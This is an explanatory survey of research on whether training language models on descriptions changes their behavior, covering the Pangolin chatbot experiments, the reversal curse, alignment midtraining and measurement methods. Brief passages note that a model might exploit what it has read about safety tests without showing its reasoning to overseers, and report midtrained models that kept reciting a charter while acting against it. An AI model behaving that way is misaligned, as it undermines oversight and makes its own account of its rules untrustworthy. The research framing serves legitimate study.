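# Limits and null results in transfer from declarative training data to model behavior

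## Descriptions, demonstrations and how transfer between them is measured

A language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Some of that text describes how something behaves, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", and some demonstrates the behavior, such as an English question followed by Pangolin's reply in German. Researchers call the descriptions declarative data, and they call it transfer when training on descriptions changes what the model does. Transfer is often weak and sometimes absent, and researchers have not agreed on why.

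The Pangolin sentence comes from *Taken out of context* by Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), who trained models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots without examples of the chatbots' behavior. The test prompt names Pangolin and includes the question "What's the weather like today?" but doesn't mention German. If the description has transferred, the model replies in German, with an answer such as "Es ist sonnig". The largest model scored zero on this task under the main test prompt, though it did well on some of the other six.

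### Repeating, concluding and acting

A tester can ask three kinds of question of a model that has read about Pangolin. The easiest kind asks the model to repeat what it read. Asked which language Pangolin uses, the model should answer German, possibly in a wording it has never seen. A harder kind asks for a conclusion that follows from a training document but appears in none, such as whether Pangolin would suit a customer who reads only French. The third kind puts the model in Pangolin's place and asks it about something else, such as the weather. A correct reply is in German and contains no statement about Pangolin.

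Berglund and colleagues found that even their smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions when prompted in new ways, but were much worse at acting on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) also made this distinction in their tests for *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote a small encyclopedia of nonsense words, with facts such as "gruds are a type of abmes". They used rephrased versions of these facts only to check that the model had learned the material. The main tests reversed the facts ("abmes include gruds") or chained two of them.

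Later training can also make a model less likely to follow a rule that it still recites. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional charter that tells dispatchers which trading ships to send out. A small share of later examples that favored profit was enough to turn the models away from the charter, but in ordinary conversation they still recited and endorsed it about as often as before. A model's account of a rule is therefore poor evidence that it follows the rule.

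The levels are also scored differently, so their raw scores are hard to compare. Testers can check recall by looking for keywords, and they can use software to detect whether a reply is in German. Lampinen and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the model gave to several possible answers. A model that knew nothing would still be right some of the time on that test, but would almost never get the weather question right by guessing.

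### Where descriptions enter training, and why developers want them to work

Developers build a modern assistant in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the text, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text but has no fixed role. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with supervised examples of good replies and then usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. Many current models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

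Midtraining falls between the two. Baines and colleagues define alignment midtraining as further training of a pretrained base model on documents that read like ordinary pretraining text but contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence later behavior. The documents have no user or assistant turns. In its own runs, the team mixed these documents one to one with normal pretraining text, then taught the model to follow instructions, and then trained it on examples of the task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a similar order, with post-training focused on mathematics, coding and question answering.

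Finetuning covers any further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller collection of text, so midtraining and post-training are both finetuning in the broad sense. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many machine-written articles, papers and stories that all assume a chosen claim is true. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) calls its own midtraining mechanically equivalent to this, and the two differ mostly in purpose and timing. Timing does not always separate them, since a forum post on Google's Gemini models, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, uses the word midtraining for training on documents after a checkpoint had already been through supervised post-training.

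The line between descriptions and demonstrations is also blurry. A short story in which an AI finds a loophole and declines to use it is on its face a description, but it demonstrates the behavior too. The charter documents that Baines and colleagues generated contained many such passages by default. When the team replaced those passages with an equal amount of purely qualitative description for two of the charter's rules, midtraining helped less. A study can thus report transfer from "documents" when part of that transfer came from demonstrations inside them.

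Developers train models on descriptions because they cannot demonstrate every situation. An assistant with access to email, code and money will meet circumstances that its training examples don't cover, and its developers would like it to act there on principles it has read about. Baines and colleagues identify two problems with examples. They cover too few situations, and even where they do cover a situation, they may fit more than one motive. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a model that learns from chat transcripts to prefer cream cheese to Brie. The transcripts fit a liking for affordable things and a liking for American things equally well. The team, working with the AI developer Anthropic, gave two copies of a model different documents explaining the preference, then identical cheese transcripts. Each copy extended the preference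 to other subjects in line with its own documents. The descriptions were useful here in combination with demonstrations, and whether they can produce a behavior on their own is a harder question.

### Out-of-context reasoning

A model might reply in German as Pangolin because the prompt says "answer in German" and the model follows the instruction. It might also reproduce the reply from memory because its training data contained the exact prompt and reply. Neither case involves transfer from a description. The remaining possibility is out-of-context reasoning, in which the model uses facts it learned in training that appear neither in the prompt nor in any written-out reasoning.

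Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, emphasizes the reasoning instead of the facts. By that definition, a model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the preceding text. For example, if a model is asked to say immediately who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and it answers "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with the winner of that year's prize internally. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Pangolin has a two-hop version, in which the prompt mentions only the assistant made by a company called Latent AI, and the model must connect Latent with Pangolin and Pangolin with German. Evans acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a model reasoned its way to such an answer or had memorized it.

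Written reasoning is ruled out because it lets the model put the description into its own context. If a model first writes "I am Pangolin, and Pangolin speaks German", the rest of the task is ordinary instruction following. The model still has to recall the description, but the stored sentence does not have to change its behavior directly. Berglund and colleagues also had a safety reason, which was that models might exploit what they have read about safety tests, and human overseers can catch this if the model has to spell it out. They sampled ten replies per chatbot to the prompts that did not invite a chain of thought, and none contained one.

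### Controls, ceilings and the share of the gap

Suppose that, after training on descriptions, a model replies in German to 10 percent of English questions. We need two other numbers to judge whether that is a lot.

A model's score can be compared with that of a control, a model that did not get the descriptions. The untrained model is the easiest control to obtain but the least informative, because any finetuning changes a model in ways unrelated to the content. In one experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained their control on the same material with only the Pangolin descriptions removed. Baines and colleagues trained theirs on an equal number of tokens of unrelated text. OpenAI compared a model that read about well-behaved AIs with one that read about badly behaved AIs and one that skipped that training stage. On its chat tests, both sets of documents gave scores equal to or better than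 no documents. If OpenAI had used only the model that skipped the stage as a control, it would have credited the documents about well-behaved AIs with gains that the other documents also produced.

The other number is the ceiling, which is how well the model does when the description is in the prompt. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 invented news items with questions that depend on them. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and the question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did well with the item in the prompt and poorly after plain finetuning on it. The smallest models struggled even with the item in the prompt, so their failure after finetuning is weak evidence about transfer.

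With both numbers in hand, there are two ways to state an effect. The gain in percentage points is the trained model's score minus the control's. The share of the gap closed is

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{control}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{control}}.$$

A share of 0 means the descriptions had no effect, and a share of 1 means they worked as well as putting them in the prompt. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits Burns and colleagues with introducing the formula in 2023, as "performance gap recovered", in research on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. Park and colleagues later applied it to finetuning on news.

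The following figures are invented. A team trains a model on descriptions of Pangolin and tests it at all three levels.

| Test (invented figures) | Control | After training on descriptions | Description in prompt | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the description | 10% | 95% | 100% | 85 | 94% |
| Draw a conclusion (yes or no) | 50% | 60% | 90% | 10 | 25% |
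| Act as Pangolin | 2% | 10% | 82% | 8 | 10% |

Measured in percentage points, concluding and acting look about equally weak. Measured as shares of the possible gain, they differ by more than a factor of two, because the yes-or-no test starts at 50 percent and has less room for improvement. Someone who saw only the top row would think the training had worked.

The share is not meaningful when the control scores above the ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes for its own data, and it is unstable when the two scores are close. On a test of school mathematics in that paper, the baseline scored 11.6 percent and the ceiling 12.6 percent, so a chance change of half a point would equal half the gap. Finetuning can also exceed the ceiling. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt and added those inferences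 to the training text. Finetuning on the enlarged text sometimes worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, finetuning made the model worse at using its prompt, although longer training often repaired this. It is therefore safer to measure the ceiling on a model that has not had the new training.

In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a system worked out a hidden rule, and the team then trained the rule into a model as a written statement. The model scored 0.50 on new cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting, so the share was zero. Training the rule in as behavior instead brought the model up to the ceiling.

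### What a null result can mean

A null result is a finding of no detectable difference from the control. It may mean that the model learned nothing from the descriptions, which researchers can easily check by asking it for the facts in new words. If the model cannot supply them, it had no knowledge to transfer, so the result is little evidence about whether models act on what they know.

A null result may instead mean that the model learned something the test did not detect. In one of the charter experiments, models reasoned in writing before choosing a ship. They sometimes quoted phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents, then picked the cheaper ship anyway. A test that recorded only the choice would have missed that the models could still recall the charter.

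The experiment may also have been too small to tell whether transfer occurred. Training runs that differ only in their random starting choice, the seed, can produce noticeably different models. The invented team's 10 percent for acting, for example, might be the average of three seeds that scored 6, 8 and 16 percent. If the control's 2 percent is treated as exact, the usual 95 percent interval for the gain then runs from below zero to about 21 points, or roughly a quarter of the gap. The team could accurately report "no significant effect" from those three runs, but not "no transfer".

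A null result can also come from too little training text or too small a model, and more seeds do not help with that. OpenAI trained on about 340 million tokens of documents, found no clear effect on its tests of models acting as agents, and listed the amount of text among the things that might have been insufficient. Baines and colleagues saw no effect in their smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters, at any amount of text they tried, though their larger models did respond.

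There are three main explanations for weak transfer. The first is that the model learns the wording of a description without acquiring a fact it can use elsewhere. The second is that more text, more varied text or a larger model would produce the missing behavior. The third is that the model has the knowledge, but the usual tests fail to bring it out.

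## The view that models learn wording rather than facts

On the view that models learn wording rather than facts, a model trained on "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" may only become more likely to write "in German" after words such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers". A person who read the sentence could also say which chatbot answers in German, but the training may have no effect on what the model writes after different wording.

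The best evidence for the view is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer when asked who or what B is. In the experiments that gave the curse its name, the order of A and B in the training sentence almost entirely determined whether the model could answer. The order should matter little if training stored the fact itself.

### The reversal experiments of 2023

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented people. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random so that no model could have read about the pairs before. For 30 of these people, every training sentence gave the name first, and for another 30, every sentence gave the description first. Another 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so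 that the models had a chance to learn that such facts appear both ways round. Every sentence came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order, because differently worded copies had helped models generalize in the Pangolin study, to which the same researchers had contributed.

The team finetuned GPT-3 base models of four sizes on these 3,600 short documents, with three seeds per size, and then tested each fact with ten new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

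| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is lower than the 96.7 percent partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model can score zero accuracy and still have learned something. After reading that Daphne Barrington directed the film, it might give her name a higher probability when asked who directed it, but not high enough to write it. The team therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. None of the 12 runs (four sizes, three seeds each) showed a statistically significant difference. In 11 of them, the right name was slightly less likely than the random one.

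Berglund and colleagues then tried to get models to reverse the facts by varying the learning rate and batch size, switching to a Llama model, rewriting the facts as questions and answers, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents with 100 paraphrases of each fact. Reverse accuracy stayed close to zero. When they put the fact in the prompt instead, with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it almost perfectly. Only the smallest model missed any, scoring 96.7 percent in one direction. The models could therefore make the inference, but training on the facts made them no better at it than models that had never seen the facts.

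These scores also show that "wording" is too narrow a term for what the largest model learned. The same-order prompts used phrasings that the models had never seen, and the largest model still gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time. It had learned an association that held when the prompt was reworded, but only in one direction.

To test whether the reversal curse affects real knowledge, the team asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked for the child instead, such as the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer (Tom Cruise), it succeeded 33 percent of the time, although a caption in the same paper gives 28 percent. The scoring was generous, counting one right answer in ten attempts as a success.

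This test is weaker than the one with invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training text gave these facts. The pairs also came from GPT-4's own answers about parents, so its perfect score in that direction was guaranteed. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. The team repeated the test on Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

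The last experiment in *The Reversal Curse* bears most directly on whether descriptions change behavior. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions that described the same behavior in one of two forms, either "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The training data contained instructions for 1,100 question-answer pairs and demonstrations for 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100 questions, models trained on the question-first instructions answered more than 80 percent correctly. Models trained on the answer-first instructions answered fewer than 7 percent correctly, a rate the team attributed to chance.

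In use, a model always sees the situation before it responds. A rule that states the response first, such as "Reply in German when a customer asks about the weather", could therefore fail to change the model's behavior even though the model can recite it. The Pangolin test avoids this problem because its prompt gives the chatbot's name, and the training sentence also starts with that name.

### What the next-word loss rewards

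The loss is the number that training tries to lower. For a language model, it is the sum of the model's surprise at each successive token. Take a sentence with only two parts, the name *N* ("Daphne Barrington") and the description *D* ("directed 'A Journey Through Time'"), and treat each part as a single token. The loss on this sentence is

$$L = -\log p(N) - \log p(D \mid N).$$

The first term is the loss on predicting the name with no preceding text. Lowering it makes "Daphne Barrington" a little more likely at the start of any document. The second term is the loss on predicting the description given the name. Lowering it makes the description more likely after the name, which is what the same-order test measures.

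Answering the reverse question requires *p*(*N* | *D*), the probability of the name given the description. The loss has no such term because the description never came before the name in the training data. Any change in that probability is a side effect of optimizing the other two terms.

In probability theory the two directions cannot come apart like this, since

$$p(N \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid N)\, p(N)}{p(D)}.$$

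Suppose there are 1,000 names and 1,000 descriptions, and an untrained model gives each of them a probability of 0.1 percent in every context. Training raises the probability of the film description after Daphne's name to 90 percent and changes nothing else. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Daphne's name given the description should then rise from 0.1 percent to about 47 percent. A language model doesn't apply this rule. It computes the two probabilities in separate passes, from different inputs, and nothing in the loss forces them to agree. In the experiments with invented people, the probability of the name given the description did not change.

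Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) generalized this point in *The Factorization Curse*. The probability of a text can be written as a product of conditional probabilities with the tokens taken in any order, so a text of *n* tokens has *n*! such products. All of them should be equal, but next-token training fits only the left-to-right one. Kitouni and colleagues say that a model suffers from the factorization curse when its product for some other order comes out different. On this account the reversal curse is one case of the factorization curse rather than a special failure of logic. A model that has memorized a list of soccer players, each name followed by nationality and position, should also struggle to find the player who matches a given nationality and position.

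Berglund and colleagues sketched a similar explanation. An update on the sentence about Daphne may alter the model's representation of her to include information about the film. It would make sense for the film's representation to gain information about Daphne too, but the update is "myopic": it depends only on how well the model predicted the description from the name. This explains why models do not reverse facts automatically, but Berglund and colleagues add that it does not rule out a model learning from experience to store such facts both ways. Doing so would help it predict ordinary text, where "A is B" and "B is A" often occur in the same document.

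### Training the model to predict in both directions

If the missing term causes the failure, training the model to predict names from descriptions should fix it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this on the invented people. They used GLM, a family of models that can train by next-token prediction or by filling blanks. In blank filling, the model predicts a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides of it. They trained on name-first sentences and asked questions in both directions.

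| Model | Training objective | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next token | 69% | 0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Blank filling | 72% | 88% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Next token | 72% | 0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Blank filling | 63% | 74% |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Next token | 67% | 0% |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | Next token | 59% | 0% |

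The GLM comparison is strong evidence because only the objective differs between the two rows. Llama's standard design cannot fill blanks because each token can draw only on earlier ones. Lv and colleagues therefore devised BICO, a finetuning method that lets tokens also draw on later ones during training and restores the usual restriction afterwards. They report that it raised reverse accuracy by about 70 points.

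Changing the training text can also help models recall facts in the reverse direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order. In a test with made-up code names, standard training scored 0 percent on unseen reversals. Reversing word by word raised this to 95.8 percent for two-word names but only 2.0 percent for five-word names, because it also reversed the words within each name. Keeping each name intact while reversing everything around it gave 100 percent at every length tested.

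The gain was much smaller on real knowledge. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters in this way and asked it to name celebrities when given one of their parents. It was right 3.6 percent of the time, against 0.9 percent for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation. With ten attempts per question, the figures were 10.4 and 3.9 percent.

Kitouni and colleagues likewise found that the details of the fix matter. On a retrieval task with invented tokens, next-token training scored 100 percent forward and 0 percent backward, and adding token-by-token reversed copies left the backward score at 0. Hiding a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to almost all, and training the model to restore them scored 100 percent in both directions. On made-up biographies, the same method recovered 68 percent of full names from birth dates,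 where next-token training recovered none. But on questions about real Wikipedia passages, it reached only 7.9 percent backward, against 4.3 percent for next-token training, and did worse forward, at 11 percent against 14. The team attributes this to the difficulty of predicting any part of a text from any other part, which is much harder than predicting the next word.

### Whether a cured model has learned the fact

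A model that passes the reverse test might have learned one fact that it can use from either end, or two associations, one for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside the models to find out which. They first confirmed that standard finetuning of a 4-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 left reverse accuracy near zero. Showing the instruction-tuned version a copy of each sentence with words hidden, followed by the full sentence, raised reverse accuracy to 45.0 percent on the invented celebrities and 16.7 percent on nonsense words. BERT, an older and smaller model built for filling blanks, reached 86.4 and 60.2 percent.

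They then allowed any part of the sentence to be hidden except the name that the reverse question asks for, so the model never had to restore that name. Reverse accuracy fell to 0 percent on every dataset where they could run the test. Seeing the full sentence did not help unless training also required the model to produce the answer in that position.

The team also compared the models' internal states when answering a question and its reverse. If both questions drew on one stored fact, these states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. The team then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. For the masked Gemma models, it could not tell reverses from unrelated facts, and for the blank-filling models, it mostly confused reverses with other facts about the same subject.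 Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model store the two directions as separate entries. They acknowledge that the classifier could detect only linear structure, so a more complicated link remains possible.

This strengthens the view that models don't learn facts as such, since it applies even to models that give the right answer, but it does not show that models are incapable of learning them. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) replaced the name of each person and relation with its own internal vector, which had no spelling. They then trained standard transformers (the design behind most current language models) to predict one end of a relation from the other. For one group of entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions. For another group, it contained only one direction, and the team tested the other. The transformers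 did very well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975. This score is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second.

When Wang and Sun spelled each entity with two tokens, like a first and last name, the same kind of model scored 0.0 percent. The loss cannot explain this contrast, because neither version's training included the reverse of any test fact. In the version without names, the models learned from other pairs that relations reverse and applied this rule to new pairs.

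Wang and Sun propose that a transformer fails to bind a person's two roles together. It builds one representation when it reads a name and another when it is about to write that name, so what it learns about the first does not carry over to the second. They also propose that people with overlapping names interfere with one another during training. A redesigned model, which predicts the representation of the next entity instead of its spelling, did learn to reverse facts. Its performance fell as more people shared a first or last name, and in deeper models it was almost zero once 20 people shared each one. Adding a memory component that kept similar names apart recovered much of the loss. The design depends on help that a general language model would not have, because the team had to specify in advance where in the network the concepts would appear.

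Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the ordinary architecture and loss. They began by proving that the curse arises in a simplified one-layer transformer. After training only on sentences of the form "Alice's husband is Bob", this model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other candidate when asked for Bob's wife.

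They then added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". None of these sentences puts Bob before Alice, but they are enough to break the tie in Alice's favor in the simplified model. An intuitive explanation is that gradient descent favors simple solutions, and the simplest weights that fit both the marriages and the identities also encode the reversed marriages.

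The method also worked in part on a real model. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters improved from near 0 to about 50 percent accuracy on 100 invented couples. The effect was fragile. Accuracy was almost 100 percent with one-token names but 10 percent with three-token names, and it ranged from 12 to 55 percent depending on the strength of the penalty on large weights during training. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all. The models also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, for example answering that Bob's wife was Bob. The result shows that next-token training can produce reversal without reversed examples, but only under conditions that ordinary training text is unlikely to meet.

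### Recognizing an answer and producing it

In the tests described so far, the model had to write the missing name. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, also had models choose from four names or descriptions. They finetuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented people, using three seeds for each.

When a person's name came before their description in training, the models showed the reversal curse on open questions. They wrote the right description for a name more than 90 percent of the time, but the right name for a description only 0.3 to 3.9 percent of the time. In the multiple-choice test, they picked the right name 65 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models had therefore learned some association from description to name, but they could use it only when the name was among the options shown.

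For people whose description came before their name in training, the models gave the right name 85 to 94 percent of the time when asked an open question. When they had to pick the same name from four options, they were right only 22 to 31 percent of the time, which is about chance. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that knew the fact.

Lin and colleagues traced this to models' tendency to recall facts starting from names. When they prompted models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact had a name as its subject in 70 to 100 percent of cases, even when the question gave a description. A model that has read only "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne" has learned no fact that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne". In one example, such a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another person on the list, had composed the work, and then chose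 him. The team tried several ways to train this tendency away, with little success.

Lin and colleagues consider the objection that the models simply chose the option that had appeared most often near the description in training, without learning that the name and description refer to the same person. They reply that this would predict equal success for the description-first people, whose names and descriptions appeared together just as often. The multiple-choice scores for name-first people are therefore evidence against a strong version of the view, in which the model stores only a one-way string of words. They fit a weaker version, in which the model stores what it reads under the person's name and the way a document is written determines whether the model can retrieve it.

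### Symmetry, transitivity and rules that don't reverse

Reversal is an instance of symmetry, a general property of relations. A relation is symmetric if it always holds in both directions, as equality does (if *a* = *b*, then *b* = *a*). It is transitive if it holds across a chain, as "less than" does (if *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*). It is reflexive if it holds between everything and itself, as equality also does (*a* = *a*). A model that learned facts should apply these properties to statements that appeared only in its training data.

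In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested all three properties on equality, inequality and inclusion. They added new tokens to existing models and trained only the vectors for those tokens. The training statements gave the basic facts, and the test asked yes-or-no questions about what followed from them. The models mostly did better than chance by a statistically significant margin. They did not answer every question correctly, but combining their answers to several phrasings of a question could recover the right answer.

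This result is compatible with the near-zero scores of Berglund and colleagues because the two tests require different kinds of answers. Shaki and colleagues put both items in the question and trained the model only on the final "yes" or "no", so it never had to produce a missing name. In this respect their test resembles the multiple-choice test, on which models also did well. They also report that a model can treat a relation as symmetric when it learned the individual statements only in training. From the structure of the learned vectors, they infer that most of the reasoning happened during training, as the vectors came to reflect the relation.

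A model can answer correctly on a chain of facts through association alone. Lampinen and colleagues finetuned models on simple syllogisms made of nonsense words, and the models scored somewhat above chance. They note that some valid conclusions are similar to what word association would produce anyway. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may well favor "All X include Z" because the words are associated. In most forms of syllogism, the conclusion suggested by association is not valid. Models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Two-hop questions, which require combining two separately learned facts, raise related difficulties but have their own body of evidence.

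Reversing a statement can also produce an error. "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice, and "Paris is a city" does not settle which city to name when asked for one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) limits its definition of the curse to pairs in which the reverse question has a valid answer, on the ground that simply swapping A and B may test for a mistake instead of an inference. Kitouni and colleagues showed that a model can make this mistake. They trained one on chains of three items, in which A leads to B and B leads to C, with crudely reversed copies added. The model then gave the item from the wrong side 44 percent of the time, as if every relation were mutual. Marking the reversed copies with separator tokens, or hiding random shares of the tokens, removed these errors.

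### How much the curse matters in practice

Language models can make the reverse inference when the fact is in the prompt, a name and its description are not always interchangeable, and pretraining text usually gives important facts in both orders. Defenders of the models can cite these points, but each resolves only part of the problem.

The models succeed when the fact is in the prompt, which shows that they understand the relation. The failure therefore comes from what training stores in the weights, which is what matters for anyone who hopes to change a model's behavior by training on descriptions. The difference between a name and a description is not a good explanation for the failure, because Berglund and colleagues intended each invented description to fit exactly one person. For example, "Who is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" has one answer in their data. They acknowledge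 that models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true, so a model might have inferred the reverse without stating it. The multiple-choice results suggest that something like this happened for some facts.

Users of large models rarely notice the reversal curse mainly because pretraining text repeats well-known facts many times, in many forms and in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues note that most facts are not well known. Frequency falls steeply from the few most common words and facts to a long tail that appear once or twice, so even a text as large as the internet gives many facts in only one direction. For example, a celebrity's name may appear very often, while the name of the celebrity's mother appears in only a few sentences, most of them about the celebrity.

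### What models from 2025 and 2026 do

The results from 2023 and 2024 come from GPT-3, GPT-4, GLM and the early Llama models, which developers have since replaced. Later measurements show a smaller gap on common knowledge and about the same gap on new facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared how well 13 models recalled facts when questions were asked in the direct and reverse order. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled less in reverse. GPT-5, for example, answered 82.9 percent of direct questions and 74 percent of reverse ones. Letting the models reason before answering narrowed the gap. In a multiple-choice version, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Lin and colleagues had found the same difference between recognizing an answer and producing it in small finetuned models, and these results show it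 in far larger models on ordinary facts.

A 9-point gap is much smaller than GPT-4's 46-point gap in 2023 (79 versus 33 percent), but the two tests used different questions, so the comparison doesn't measure progress. GPT-5's score also doesn't show that current training stores facts in a reversible form, because its training text probably stated many of these facts in both directions. Testers can control the order only with new facts, and small recent models still fail on those. The base Gemma 3 model tested by Coda-Forno and colleagues and the Llama 3.2 model tested by Ma and colleagues both scored close to zero after standard finetuning on one direction. A document that introduces a fictional chatbot or a new rule for an AI is more like these cases than like a well-known fact such as the capital of France.

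Written reasoning may help because it lets a model use facts in the direction it learned them. If it cannot name the child of a given parent, it can propose possible children and check who their parents are. *Distilling Directional Verification* (October 2026) applies this idea to training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The larger model's answers to reverse questions were unreliable. Labels were more accurate when it instead scored each candidate child by how strongly it associated that child with the given parent, and this held for every way of combining the scores.

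Diffusion language models can test whether left-to-right prediction causes the reversal curse. They write by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so their training should contain the missing term. They do suffer less from the curse, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), also from October, cites recent analyses in which reversal failures persisted. The proposed causes include names that the model breaks into fragments, training data that favors one direction, and how far the forward and reverse questions share an internal representation. The paper distinguishes two requirements that the earlier debate had conflated. The architecture must be able to represent the reverse association, and an update learned from one form of the question must also take effect when the question is asked in the other form. Diffusion models meet the first requirement by design but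 can still fail the second.

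## The view that the training text or the model was too small

The reversal experiments trained models on a few thousand short documents about invented people. One objection to these results is that models learn real facts from much more varied text. Pretraining text states that Paris is the capital of France in travel guides, novels, tables and quizzes, in many wordings, sometimes with Paris first and sometimes with France first. A model trained on the single sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" that then fails to answer in German may only have needed more text, more varied text or more parameters.

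An experimenter can vary the amount of training text and the size of the model separately, so this objection is easier to test than most. The results depend a good deal on which one changes.

### Copies and paraphrases

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues began by repeating a one-sentence description of each of seven invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Of the other three, one answers wrongly on purpose, one extracts a name from a tweet, and one labels a text as positive or negative. The team finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model on 300 identical copies of each description for up to five epochs (passes through the data), then gave it 100 test questions per chatbot.

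The best of these models acted correctly 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for GPT-3 before finetuning. The team attributes the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. Training for one epoch also worked better than training for five, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had only needed more repetition.

They then replaced the copies with paraphrases. For each chatbot they wrote five versions by hand and prompted ChatGPT for more until they had 300, discarding any that left out required words such as "German". The paraphrases varied in style, and one read "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example of the behavior. With the paraphrases, GPT-3 acted correctly 17 percent of the time.

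The team also tried adding demonstrations of other behaviors. They described three more chatbots, which they did not test, and included 50 examples of each one doing its job. A model might learn from these that a chatbot's description predicts what it does. With identical copies of the descriptions, the model still did no better than before finetuning. With paraphrases, the demonstrations raised accuracy to 37 percent, so variety in wording was what mattered. When the demonstrations were included, paraphrasing a tenth of the copies was enough for the model to do better than before finetuning.

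The paraphrases did not have to make up most of the training text either. When the team added ordinary web text until it was 80 percent of the data, accuracy fell only modestly. This is some evidence that the result is not peculiar to a tiny dataset about chatbots, although any one subject makes up far less than 20 percent of pretraining data.

Paraphrases helped much less in the two-hop version, where the prompt mentioned only Latent's AI assistant and the model had to combine facts from two documents. The best score was 9 percent, from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Most of the success came from the task of answering in German, and only with some prompts. With one prompt, the GPT-3 models answered in German on most test questions, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts. On the other six tasks they scored close to zero.

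### Why small models could repeat a description but not follow it

Berglund and colleagues measured recall separately from behavior, with 50 prompts that the models had not seen in training. Given enough data, even the smallest models reached the best possible recall score, but they did worse than larger models when they had to act on the information.

A recall prompt is about the chatbot, so a good answer looks much like the training text, and 300 paraphrases have already made "German" likely in many kinds of sentence about Pangolin. A reply to "What's the weather like today?" looks like none of them. To reply in German, the model has to treat what it stored about Pangolin as an instruction and be able to follow it. Small models often can't follow it even when the instruction is in the prompt. With paraphrases and demonstrations, the scores differ by task.

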